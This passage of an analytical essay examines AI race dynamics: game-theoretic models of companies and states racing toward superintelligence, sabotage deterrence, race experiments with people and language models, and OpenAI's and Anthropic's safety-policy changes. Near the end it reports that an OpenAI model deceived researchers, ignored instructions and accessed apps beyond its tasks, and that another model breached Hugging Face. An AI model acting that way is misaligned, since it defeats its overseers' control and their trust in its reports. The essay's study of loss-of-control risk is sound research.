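In Gan's model, each developer chooses one speed for the whole period, so a cautious developer can't use its restraint to win a rival's cooperation. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can respond to each other. If a leader at the safety threshold slows down, its rival may catch up and then match its pace. In one of their examples, if the rival refuses to cooperate, the leader loses only 1.5 per cent of its expected profits before it goes back to racing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company can slow its rivals by committing itself to more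 safety, provided that the rivals believe it. Whether slowing down would lead others to do the same therefore depends on the particular rivals, and a company can test this in small steps, at least when its lead is large enough to risk a little of it.

The models also reach different conclusions about openness because they study different kinds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how close their rivals are and can respond only by cutting safety, so the knowledge usually increases the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms learn whether a rival is keeping to a pace, which lets them punish cheating. In Gan's, developers share the discoveries themselves, which removes the lead they were racing for. Publishing a ranking of companies' AI capabilities could therefore make a race worse if the companies have no agreement to slow down, but could help sustain such an agreement if they have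 one.

The models also don't settle how many companies there should be. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two developers, 75 per cent with three, and 81 per cent with four or five. But in that version, Gan assumes that adding a developer doesn't increase the danger if everyone keeps to the same pace. Polborn's result points the other way. Going from one company to two is the most clearly dangerous step, because a monopolist has nobody to beat. Before using this to justify merging AI companies, a government would also have to consider what a single company might do with so much power, which none of the models includes.

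All four models also treat loss of control as one sudden disaster whose likelihood the companies know. They don't cover gradual delegation to AI, in which no company can identify the decision that went too far. They also leave out the possibility that a small accident frightens companies into slowing down, or that a run of good luck persuades them the danger was imaginary.

The developers in Gan's model and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's count only their own losses. Even companies that cooperated perfectly with each other could therefore choose to race, as the firms facing a 39 per cent chance of disaster did.

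## Is it rational for a state to race if losing control would ruin both sides?

A government seems to have a much stronger reason than a company to hold back, because it would lose the country it governs in an AI disaster, while most of the harm from a company's disaster can fall on other people. But holding back doesn't protect a country from its rival's AI, which could escape control and ruin both countries, or stay under control and let the rival dominate. Whether racing is rational therefore depends on what a government expects its rival to do, and on whether its own restraint makes a disaster less likely.

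### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gains A, and the other gains a smaller amount, B. If only one accelerates, the careful one still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

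Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25 per cent. Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 75 per cent. Coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, so the extra chance is worth 20. The country then has to subtract the cost of the danger. If that cost is 10, the payoffs are as follows, with the country's own payoff first:

| Danger costs each country 10 | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
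|---|---|---|
| Country is careful | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| Country accelerates | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Accelerating pays better whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and get 50, although both would prefer 60. The payoffs change if the danger costs each country 30:

| Danger costs each country 30 | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country is careful | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
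| Country accelerates | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. Each country does better by matching what it expects its rival to do, so both being careful is an equilibrium, and so is both accelerating. In general, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x) × (A − B) is greater than c, and a trust dilemma if it is less.

The kind of agreement that would work depends on which dilemma states face. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country gains by breaking an agreement even if it is certain that its rival will keep it, so the agreement needs penalties. In a trust dilemma, each country only needs enough confidence that the other will keep the agreement. With the payoffs in the second table, being careful is the better choice if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful (20 divided by 30). If the loss from the danger were 200, a likelihood of just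 over 10 per cent would be enough. But however large the loss, being careful is not worthwhile against a rival that is certain to accelerate, because the country suffers the loss either way.

Hunter Ash, a critic of AI treaties, argued that states are in a trust dilemma only if the chance of disaster is well above 50 per cent. His reason was that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that refrains has nothing to retaliate with. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, argues that the threshold depends on how bad the disaster would be. If a disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, and nothing changes if nobody builds AGI, then building it alone is a losing bet when the chance of disaster is above 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 50 per cent if k is 1, 10 per cent if k is 9, and 1 per cent if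 k is 99. A reader of the post objected that a leader might value winning much more than this suggests, for example because they hope superintelligence would cure ageing.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) suggests that cumulative risks from misuse, misalignment and the spread of AI could create conditions for cooperation. In a second version of Abraham and colleagues' model, countries keep earning money from ordinary AI until one of them reaches AGI. With the payoffs in the first table, a country gains 10 by accelerating against a careful rival. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, careful development would need to earn only about 1.1 more per year than accelerated development to remove the incentive to accelerate. If the chance is 50 per cent, it would need to earn 10 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain as AGI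 gets closer. Even the smaller amount may be unrealistic, since a country that accelerates would normally have better AI to sell in the meantime.

### The case against racing, on its own assumptions

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. According to the paper, the case for a race must assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. The paper accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and examines what would happen.

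Racing could lead to war, because a nuclear power that is about to lose its ability to retaliate has a reason to attack the leading country's data centres or chip factories first. It might use a cyberattack or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the war limited. The leader could avoid this if its rival hadn't noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then it wouldn't need to race. It could also try to keep its project secret, but that would be hard. Or its rival might hold off because it expected to win the race itself, in which case the leader would not be far enough ahead to take time for safety. Better security would make it harder for the rival to keep up by stealing the leader's research, but that would give the rival more reason to attack.

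A country that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. A system that could defeat every other country's armed forces could presumably defeat its owner's too. Such a large advantage would probably require very fast progress, which would also make control harder. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people directing it could overpower their own government, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

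This is a good reply to people like Aschenbrenner, who expect superintelligence to bring dominance and want the United States to get it first. It doesn't prove that a government should always refuse to race, because Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. In their example of a case where racing is rational, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. It also considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Building is then the safer choice, because it carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster instead of 20 per cent.

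An agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 per cent would reverse that choice. Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement is possible because states face a trust dilemma, so inspections could be imperfect as long as they reassured both sides. They acknowledge that arms control often fails because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating also see military secrets. They expect superintelligence to be easier to inspect than most AI because a project to build it would look different from civilian work. That seems doubtful now that companies such as Anthropic sell coding agents and use them to automate AI research. An inspector looking for a superintelligence project would have to examine the industry's most valuable commercial secrets. Katzke and Futerman note that inspection would also become harder if developers could spread training across many sites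 or train with much less computing power.

### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In Tan's model, the first of two states to launch AGI pays a cost I. With probability π it keeps control and wins a prize worth V. Otherwise, both states suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

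Launching first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Letting the rival launch first: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Launching first is better whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

Suppose the chance of keeping control is 80 per cent, launching costs 8, the prize is worth 30 and a disaster means a loss of 100 for each state. The expected payoff is −4 for launching first and −20 for letting the rival do it, so the state launches even though it expects to lose. If the loss from a disaster is 400 instead, the payoffs are −64 and −80, and the state still launches.

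Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it begins at 10, the smallest prize that makes launching better than letting the rival launch, and ends at 35, where launching becomes worthwhile in its own right. When the loss from disaster rises to 400, the range still begins at 10 but extends to 110. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of prizes for which a rational state launches at an expected loss.

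A higher chance of losing control does discourage launching, because a state that loses control doesn't get the prize. If the chance of keeping control fell from 80 to 25 per cent, the state would launch only for a prize of at least 32, so 30 would not be enough. In Tan's model, a state could therefore decide against launching because of evidence that control is unlikely to work, but not because of evidence that failure would be worse than people thought.

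A state has more reason to launch first if it believes its rival is careless. Suppose losing control after any launch would still do damage worth 100, but a state thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of controlling its own AI and that its rival has only a 70 per cent chance. By launching first, it expects to reduce the damage it suffers by 10, which is more than the cost of launching, so it would launch even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". It grows with the damage a disaster would do, so the people most worried about AI could be the most eager to launch it.

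Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons. A state that doesn't launch a nuclear attack can expect to survive if its rival is also deterred, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait. In the AGI model, waiting never prevents an AGI launch, because the rival always launches instead. Tan defends this assumption by saying the model describes a race already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues describe states deciding whether to begin one.

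The result depends heavily on the rival being certain to launch. If the rival might also wait, the harm from disaster no longer cancels out. When that harm is 100, the state in the first example should wait if it is more than 80 per cent confident that its rival will wait too. When the harm is 400, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. A worse disaster then makes restraint easier, as in the trust dilemma.

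Tan's comparison also leaves out the safety a state could gain by delaying. In the model, more research time makes control more likely, but the comparison is between launching now and being beaten now. If the rival needed another year, waiting could make both states' systems safer. Tan accepts that a state with reliable information that its rival was far from launching would have time to wait. But the same kind of information could cause a sprint near the end, because a state that saw its rival about to launch might rush out an unsafe system first.

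Tan treats the acceleration of AI in the United States and China as evidence for the model, since it happened while experts were warning of disaster. But governments might accelerate because they don't believe the warnings, or because they want the economic benefits. There is also little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, so the certainty that Tan's result requires doesn't fit the present very well, though it might fit the last few weeks before a launch.

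### When would both states choose a moratorium?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, argue that self-interest could lead states to stop racing. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and four quantities determine which choice is better:

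- the capability gap, Δ, which is how far one state is ahead;
- the winner's advantage, W, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0 if it does as well as the winner;
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1;
- the uncertainty, σ. Roussel and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins, so it really measures how much luck affects who does.

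They assume that a state has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it wins by racing and no chance if it wins after pausing.

If two equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.2 both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning safely, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's speed advantage of 0.15/0.2 = 0.75 raises its chance of winning to 1/(1 + e^−0.75), or 68 per cent, but the racer might also cause a disaster. Its expected payoff is 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15C). If C is above 0.76, this is less than 0.5, so a state would rather pause if its rival does.

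If its rival races, a state that pauses still has a 32 per cent chance of winning, and it wins safely. Otherwise the rival wins, with a 15 per cent chance of disaster. If a win is worth 1 and a disaster is a loss of C, the state's expected payoff is 0.32 − 0.68 × 0.15C if it pauses and 0.425 − 0.15C if it races. Pausing is better if C is above 2.16, so beyond that level a state pauses whatever its rival does.

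The table shows these results and those for a state whose lead of 0.2 gives it a 73 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Outcome | What the states do | Cost of disaster if they are level | Cost of disaster if one leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 0.76 | Below 0.70 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 0.76 to 2.16 | Does not occur |
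| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 0.70 to 1.57 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 2.16 | Above 1.57 |

Subversion happens because a lead affects the two states differently. The leader will probably win without taking risks, while the laggard has little chance unless it takes them. Pausing is more attractive when winning has less of an advantage over losing safely. If losing safely were worth 0.3 rather than nothing, the two cutoffs for evenly matched states would fall from 0.76 and 2.16 to 0.23 and 1.22.

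Most people would surely consider human extinction more than 2.16 times as bad as winning a technological race is good. By that standard, the evenly matched states should already be in Safe Harmony. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited now because governments act on the danger they perceive. They argue that this perception is growing, citing public opinion, warnings by researchers and the creation of government AI safety institutes. But creating an institute to test AI is a much smaller step for a government than giving up superintelligence.

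The model also makes pausing look more attractive than a real moratorium would be. When both states pause, one of them still gets a perfectly safe superintelligence, and a state that pauses while its rival races can still win. If pausing meant that a state stopped and couldn't win, its payoff against a racing rival would be −0.15C, compared with 0.425 − 0.15C if it raced. The expected loss from disaster would be the same either way, as in Tan's model, so racing would be better however large C was. Safe Harmony would disappear for evenly matched states, and a moratorium would again depend on trust.

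### Where does the 15 per cent come from?

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent risk on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In an older survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 per cent. But these are opinions about how AI will turn out overall, whereas the model depends on how much more dangerous AI becomes when a state races instead of pausing.

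The same number sets both the chance of disaster and how much speed a state gains by racing, so making racing more dangerous also increases its speed advantage. The table shows how the cutoffs for the evenly matched states change with the risk, first with the speed advantage tied to the risk, as in the model, and then with the speed advantage fixed at 0.75.

| Risk of disaster if a racing state wins | Pause if the rival pauses (speed tied to risk) | Pause whatever the rival does (speed tied to risk) | Pause if the rival pauses (speed fixed) | Pause whatever the rival does (speed fixed) |
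|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | C above 1.2 | C above 1.7 | C above 4.3 | C above 9.6 |
| 15% | C above 0.76 | C above 2.16 | C above 0.76 | C above 2.16 |
| 30% | C above 0.3 | C above 3.1 | Any C | C above 0.3 |

If more dangerous racing is also faster, a state becomes less willing to pause alone as the danger grows, because its rival becomes harder to beat. If speed stays fixed as the danger grows, the state becomes more willing to pause alone, and the results depend much more on the risk. In both cases, a moratorium could be in both states' interests if the disaster is bad enough. The exact cutoffs mean little until someone can estimate separately how much danger and how much speed racing adds.

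### Why the models disagree

Tan agrees with Katzke and Futerman that superintelligence could bring dominance and that losing control of it would ruin everyone. They disagree about what the rival does if a state waits. Tan assumes that the rival launches anyway, so waiting would not prevent the disaster. Katzke and Futerman assume that the rival may wait too, so restraint by both states can prevent the disaster, and a worse disaster gives both more reason to seek that restraint. Abraham and colleagues' model produces both results. A larger shared loss makes a careful country more willing to trust a careful rival, but it doesn't change the country's best response to a rival that is certain to accelerate.

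Roussel and colleagues add the possibility that a state can reduce the danger by pausing alone, because it might still win with a safe system. That assumption produces Safe Harmony and is the hardest to defend. It would be more plausible for a country that slowed down to do more safety work than for one that stopped.

All these models treat a state as a single person with settled aims. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out domestic politics, such as an American president's need to win elections every four years. A leader might race to avoid looking weak before an election, even if the country would be safer waiting.

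### Could the threat of sabotage stop a race?

A threat of sabotage could discourage racing because the loss would fall only on the state that raced, so it wouldn't cancel out. With the payoffs in the first table, an expected loss of more than 20 from sabotage would make careful development the better choice whatever the rival did.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose building on such threats in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect major powers to deter each other from dangerous AI projects by being able to disable them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and suggesting how to keep it stable, not calling for attacks. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote,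 Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that officials who fear falling behind might otherwise "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control".

The sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or tampering with a model and escalate to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives precedents, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. It also mentions American cyber sabotage of North Korea, which built nuclear weapons anyway. None of these countries could have retaliated as China or the United States could today. Deterrence would also require each side to see what the other was building and be able to stop it. Rendall and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether cyberattacks would be enough.

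A threat to attack a nuclear power is also hard to believe. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival's project will ruin the government's own country, and that an attack would halve that chance but carry a 15 per cent risk of nuclear war. Attacking would raise the total danger to about 24 per cent, so the rival could reasonably expect the government not to attack. If the chance of ruin were 60 per cent, attacking would reduce the total danger to about 40 per cent, and the threat would be credible. Deterrence might therefore work only once a project had become extremely dangerous, when little time was left to negotiate. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States did risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

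Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in deterrence because, unlike a race, it would slow both sides down. But they worry that it could lead to military escalation, a danger Katzke and Futerman also see in racing. They also expect the threat to change as AI companies improve their security. If frontier projects become very hard to hack or sabotage covertly, a government that wants to stop one will be able to threaten little except a missile strike.

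## Do real competitors take more risk when they are behind?

In models of races between companies and between states, each side works out its best response and acts on it. Real people may be more cautious or more reckless. Two experiments have tested this by putting people and language models in a simple AI race. There is also a public record of when the leading AI companies loosened their safety rules and when they held a model back.

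### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, and 340 of them finished the experiment. Each ran an imaginary company racing against one other participant's. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more:

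| Player's choice | Pay if the rival chooses Safe | Pay if the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

These sums were small compared with the prize of 100 units (£2), which went to whoever was ahead at the end. Players who tied split it. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players never knew which round would be the last.

Players who chose Unsafe risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer one. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In the 60 per cent group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

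These rules strongly reward taking a little risk. In a nine-round race between two players who always choose Safe, each earns 59 units. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize unless a setback occurs. Even in the 90 per cent group, the risk of a setback is then only 10 per cent, so the player can expect about 99 units. But if both players in that group always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 7 units.

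Players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and that people's attitude to risk, measured by which gamble they picked in a separate test, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The lower risk may therefore not be the only reason that the 10 per cent group chose Unsafe more often.

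### Did being behind matter?

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rival's last move. When a player has just chosen Safe and would otherwise be equally likely to choose either option next, the estimated chance of choosing Unsafe rises from 50 to about 65 per cent if the rival has just chosen Unsafe.

Being behind had a smaller and less certain effect. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step behind raised the same 50 per cent chance to about 57 per cent. If position made no difference, an effect at least this large would turn up by luck about 5 per cent of the time. Leaving out each player's first move raises that 5 per cent to 11 per cent.

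The pattern also reversed among players who had just chosen Unsafe, who were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. When Fernández Domingos and Han pooled all the cases, players who were ahead chose Unsafe a little more often, if anything. This is partly because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

The paper's title therefore claims more than its data show. The evidence that people match a rival's risks is somewhat better, but some pairs may have made the same choices simply because both people liked Unsafe. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for differences between pairs, the estimated effect of the rival's last move fell by more than half.

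The rules also gave losing players a special reason to choose Unsafe. Unsafe paid 1.4 units more per round whatever the rival did, and a player who was sure to lose could collect this extra money without risking a setback. A real AI disaster might also harm the company in second place.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 54 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

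People also varied much more than any one AI model did. Pham and colleagues sorted most of the races into 11 common patterns of play and found people in all of them, while Claude Opus 5 used only two. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas people hardly responded to the difference. Claude Opus 5's choices resembled the predictions of a theoretical model in which the highest-earning strategies spread through a population. In that model, players choose Unsafe 99 per cent of the time when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, and 2 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent.

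Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last, which fits the idea that players take more risks when they are behind. But when the researchers told it that the company's boss liked taking risks, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent), again probably because a player who often chooses Unsafe tends to end up in front. Adding competitors did not consistently raise or lower the rate at which GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe, which was 16 per cent with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five.

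Instructions affected the models' choices far more than position in the race did. Describing the boss as very bold instead of very cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that asks an AI system for advice about a race might therefore get advice that reflects the attitude to risk in its own question.

The models may not have understood the game, either. Pham and colleagues tested this with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence about the seven models in the main comparison, some of which are much more capable, but it is a good reason not to treat their choices as careful strategy. Pham and colleagues call their results exploratory.

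### From a short game to a company

A 20-minute game can show that people sometimes match a rival's risks even when this endangers their own winnings, but not how often an AI company would do so. The players decided alone, within two minutes, over a prize of £2. A company's decision to release a model can take months and involve lawyers, safety staff and customers, with billions of dollars at stake.

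The game also left out harm to other people, since a setback cost only the player who suffered it. Companies might take more risks than the players did, because others would bear most of the damage from an AI disaster. Or they might take fewer, because many people are less willing to gamble with strangers' lives than with £2.

A more basic limitation of the experiment is that every player had a rival, so its results can't separate the effect of competition on Unsafe play from the effect of the higher pay. Real companies present the same problem, because nobody can observe how OpenAI or Anthropic would behave without the other. The best available substitute is to ask what reason a company gave for a decision, whether the details fit that reason, and what else could explain the decision.

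### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards its models need as they become more dangerous. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep safeguards "at a level more protective". Critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2025).

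OpenAI clearly wrote this clause because of rivalry, since a rival's behaviour triggers it. But the clause only permits OpenAI to change its requirements, and is not evidence that it has done so.

The conditions also make much more sense for misuse than for loss of control. Suppose a rival releases a model that will help anyone make a biological weapon. If OpenAI's model refuses to help a criminal, the criminal can use the rival's instead, so OpenAI's safeguard may no longer protect many people. But if the rival releases a model that might escape human control, a second such model from OpenAI would add to the danger, so OpenAI would find it hard to weaken its safeguards against loss of control without increasing the overall risk.

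### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the policy listed levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require to keep risk acceptable. The policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outstripped its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. This requirement did not depend on what other companies did.

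Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. The table lists some of the changes that reduced or narrowed its commitments, with the reasons Anthropic gave in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements to a model, instead of three | The shorter interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones |
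| March 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance | Unnecessary complexity |
| May 2025 | The security standard for its third safety level, ASL-3, no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Theft by insiders matters little to the dangers that this standard addresses |
| February 2026 | No more promise to pause regardless of what rivals do | A company that paused alone might leave the least careful developers in front |
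| July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some information is too sensitive to share so widely as the company grows |

Only the February 2026 change refers to rivals. Commercial pressure may have made the other changes convenient too, but each has its own plausible explanation. The longer interval between assessments could even have improved safety.

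In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

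Anthropic still promises to delay AI development in two situations, but only for very capable models, such as one that could replace all of its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and this promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic will then wait until its own safety measures are at least as good.

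If Anthropic were level with or behind a careless rival, neither promise would apply, and Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing". Its written policy therefore requires more caution when Anthropic is ahead. Similarly, Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a team with a larger lead will choose more safety.

Anthropic attributed the change partly to competition. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor, and the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. These statements call for some caution, because blaming competitors sounds better than admitting to wanting the revenue. But the company also promised delays if it was ahead, which it would have had no need to do if it wanted only more freedom. However, "clear evidence"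 of a lead may be so rare that the promise hardly restricts the company.

Rivalry was probably a cause, but it was rivalry that Anthropic expected to face. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses and others go ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the promise before keeping it had made the company fall behind anyone.

Other parts of the rewrite have a different cause. Anthropic found that listing specific safeguards for future models was too rigid, which would have been a reason to change that even without competitors. It must also now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers already impose, its board and an independent trust must approve the report.

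Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks that Anthropic has basically given up on firm barriers to releasing a model and now relies on arguments it finds reasonable. He still thinks it is better to abandon a commitment openly than to break it quietly just before a release. But the change gives rivals less reason to stop at a fixed point, because they can no longer count on Anthropic to stop there.

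### Testing time and spending on safety

According to The Decoder, reports emerged in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. OpenAI had recently begun relying more on automated tests. It said in its 2025 framework that its tests had to keep up because it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new round of training.

Competition could explain both the frequent releases and the shorter reviews, but shorter reviews don't necessarily make the models less safe. A small update to a model OpenAI has already tested thoroughly may need only a few days of checks, and automated tests can do in an hour what once took a team a week. Automated tests are less useful for finding dangers nobody has thought to test for. To show that rivalry reduced safety, we would need to know how long OpenAI spent testing comparable models, and whether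 it spent less time when a competitor was about to release something.

The dates alone are hard to interpret, as the release of GPT-6 Astra shows. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that this was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later, which doesn't by itself show that the company rushed, because it had said by 18 August that Astra might reach this level and had continued to test it in the meantime. Under the framework, a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development as well as before release.

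The same month, OpenAI began to rewrite the framework itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connects this to Astra's hacking ability and to the breach of Hugging Face by another unreleased OpenAI model. The immediate cause was therefore what OpenAI's own models could do and had done, although competition may have helped speed up their development.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives one of the few public figures for the resources that safety requires. OpenAI's new monitoring increases the computing needed for its work by about 20 per cent. That is a substantial overhead for a company short of chips, and OpenAI accepted it during intense competition. But it did so after a public and embarrassing failure, so the figure shows how much computing OpenAI will use to prevent a repeat, not how much it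 devotes to dangers that haven't yet caused trouble.

Staffing isn't a clearer guide. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the report is right, a company can move safety staff into other teams without doing less safety work. Nobody has published comparable figures for total safety spending at the leading companies, so we can't tell whether those that fall behind spend less.

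### Models that companies held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond the tasks they had given it.

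OpenAI's decision not to release the model is the best evidence that a leading company will accept a commercial loss because of its safety tests. The faults the tests found directly concerned control, and OpenAI was competing hard at the time, so rivalry does not always override safety.

The cancellation is limited evidence for two reasons. First, a model that ignores instructions and uses applications without permission is also a bad product, so OpenAI had an ordinary commercial reason to cancel. Second, the decision delayed OpenAI by a few weeks but didn't lose it its place in the race. It had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two more GPT-6 models the week before the cancellation, and it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The case would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had been far behind, or if customers would never have noticed the fault.

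*OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI also paused parts of its work on its most advanced models after the Hugging Face breach. Here too OpenAI slowed down despite its rivals, but only after an accident. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases, which suggests the effect has lasted at least a few months.

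Anthropic has restricted access to some of its models instead of cancelling them. In November 2026, it announced two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is meant for cybersecurity and biomedical research.

The restriction probably costs Anthropic some sales of Mythos, and a company that cared only about beating its rivals might have sold it more widely. But Anthropic can still sell nearly all of the model's abilities to everyone through Fable, so it has given up much less than OpenAI did by shelving a model. The restriction also mainly addresses misuse and does little to prevent loss of control inside Anthropic, where staff can use a model before any customer does.

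### Two resignations

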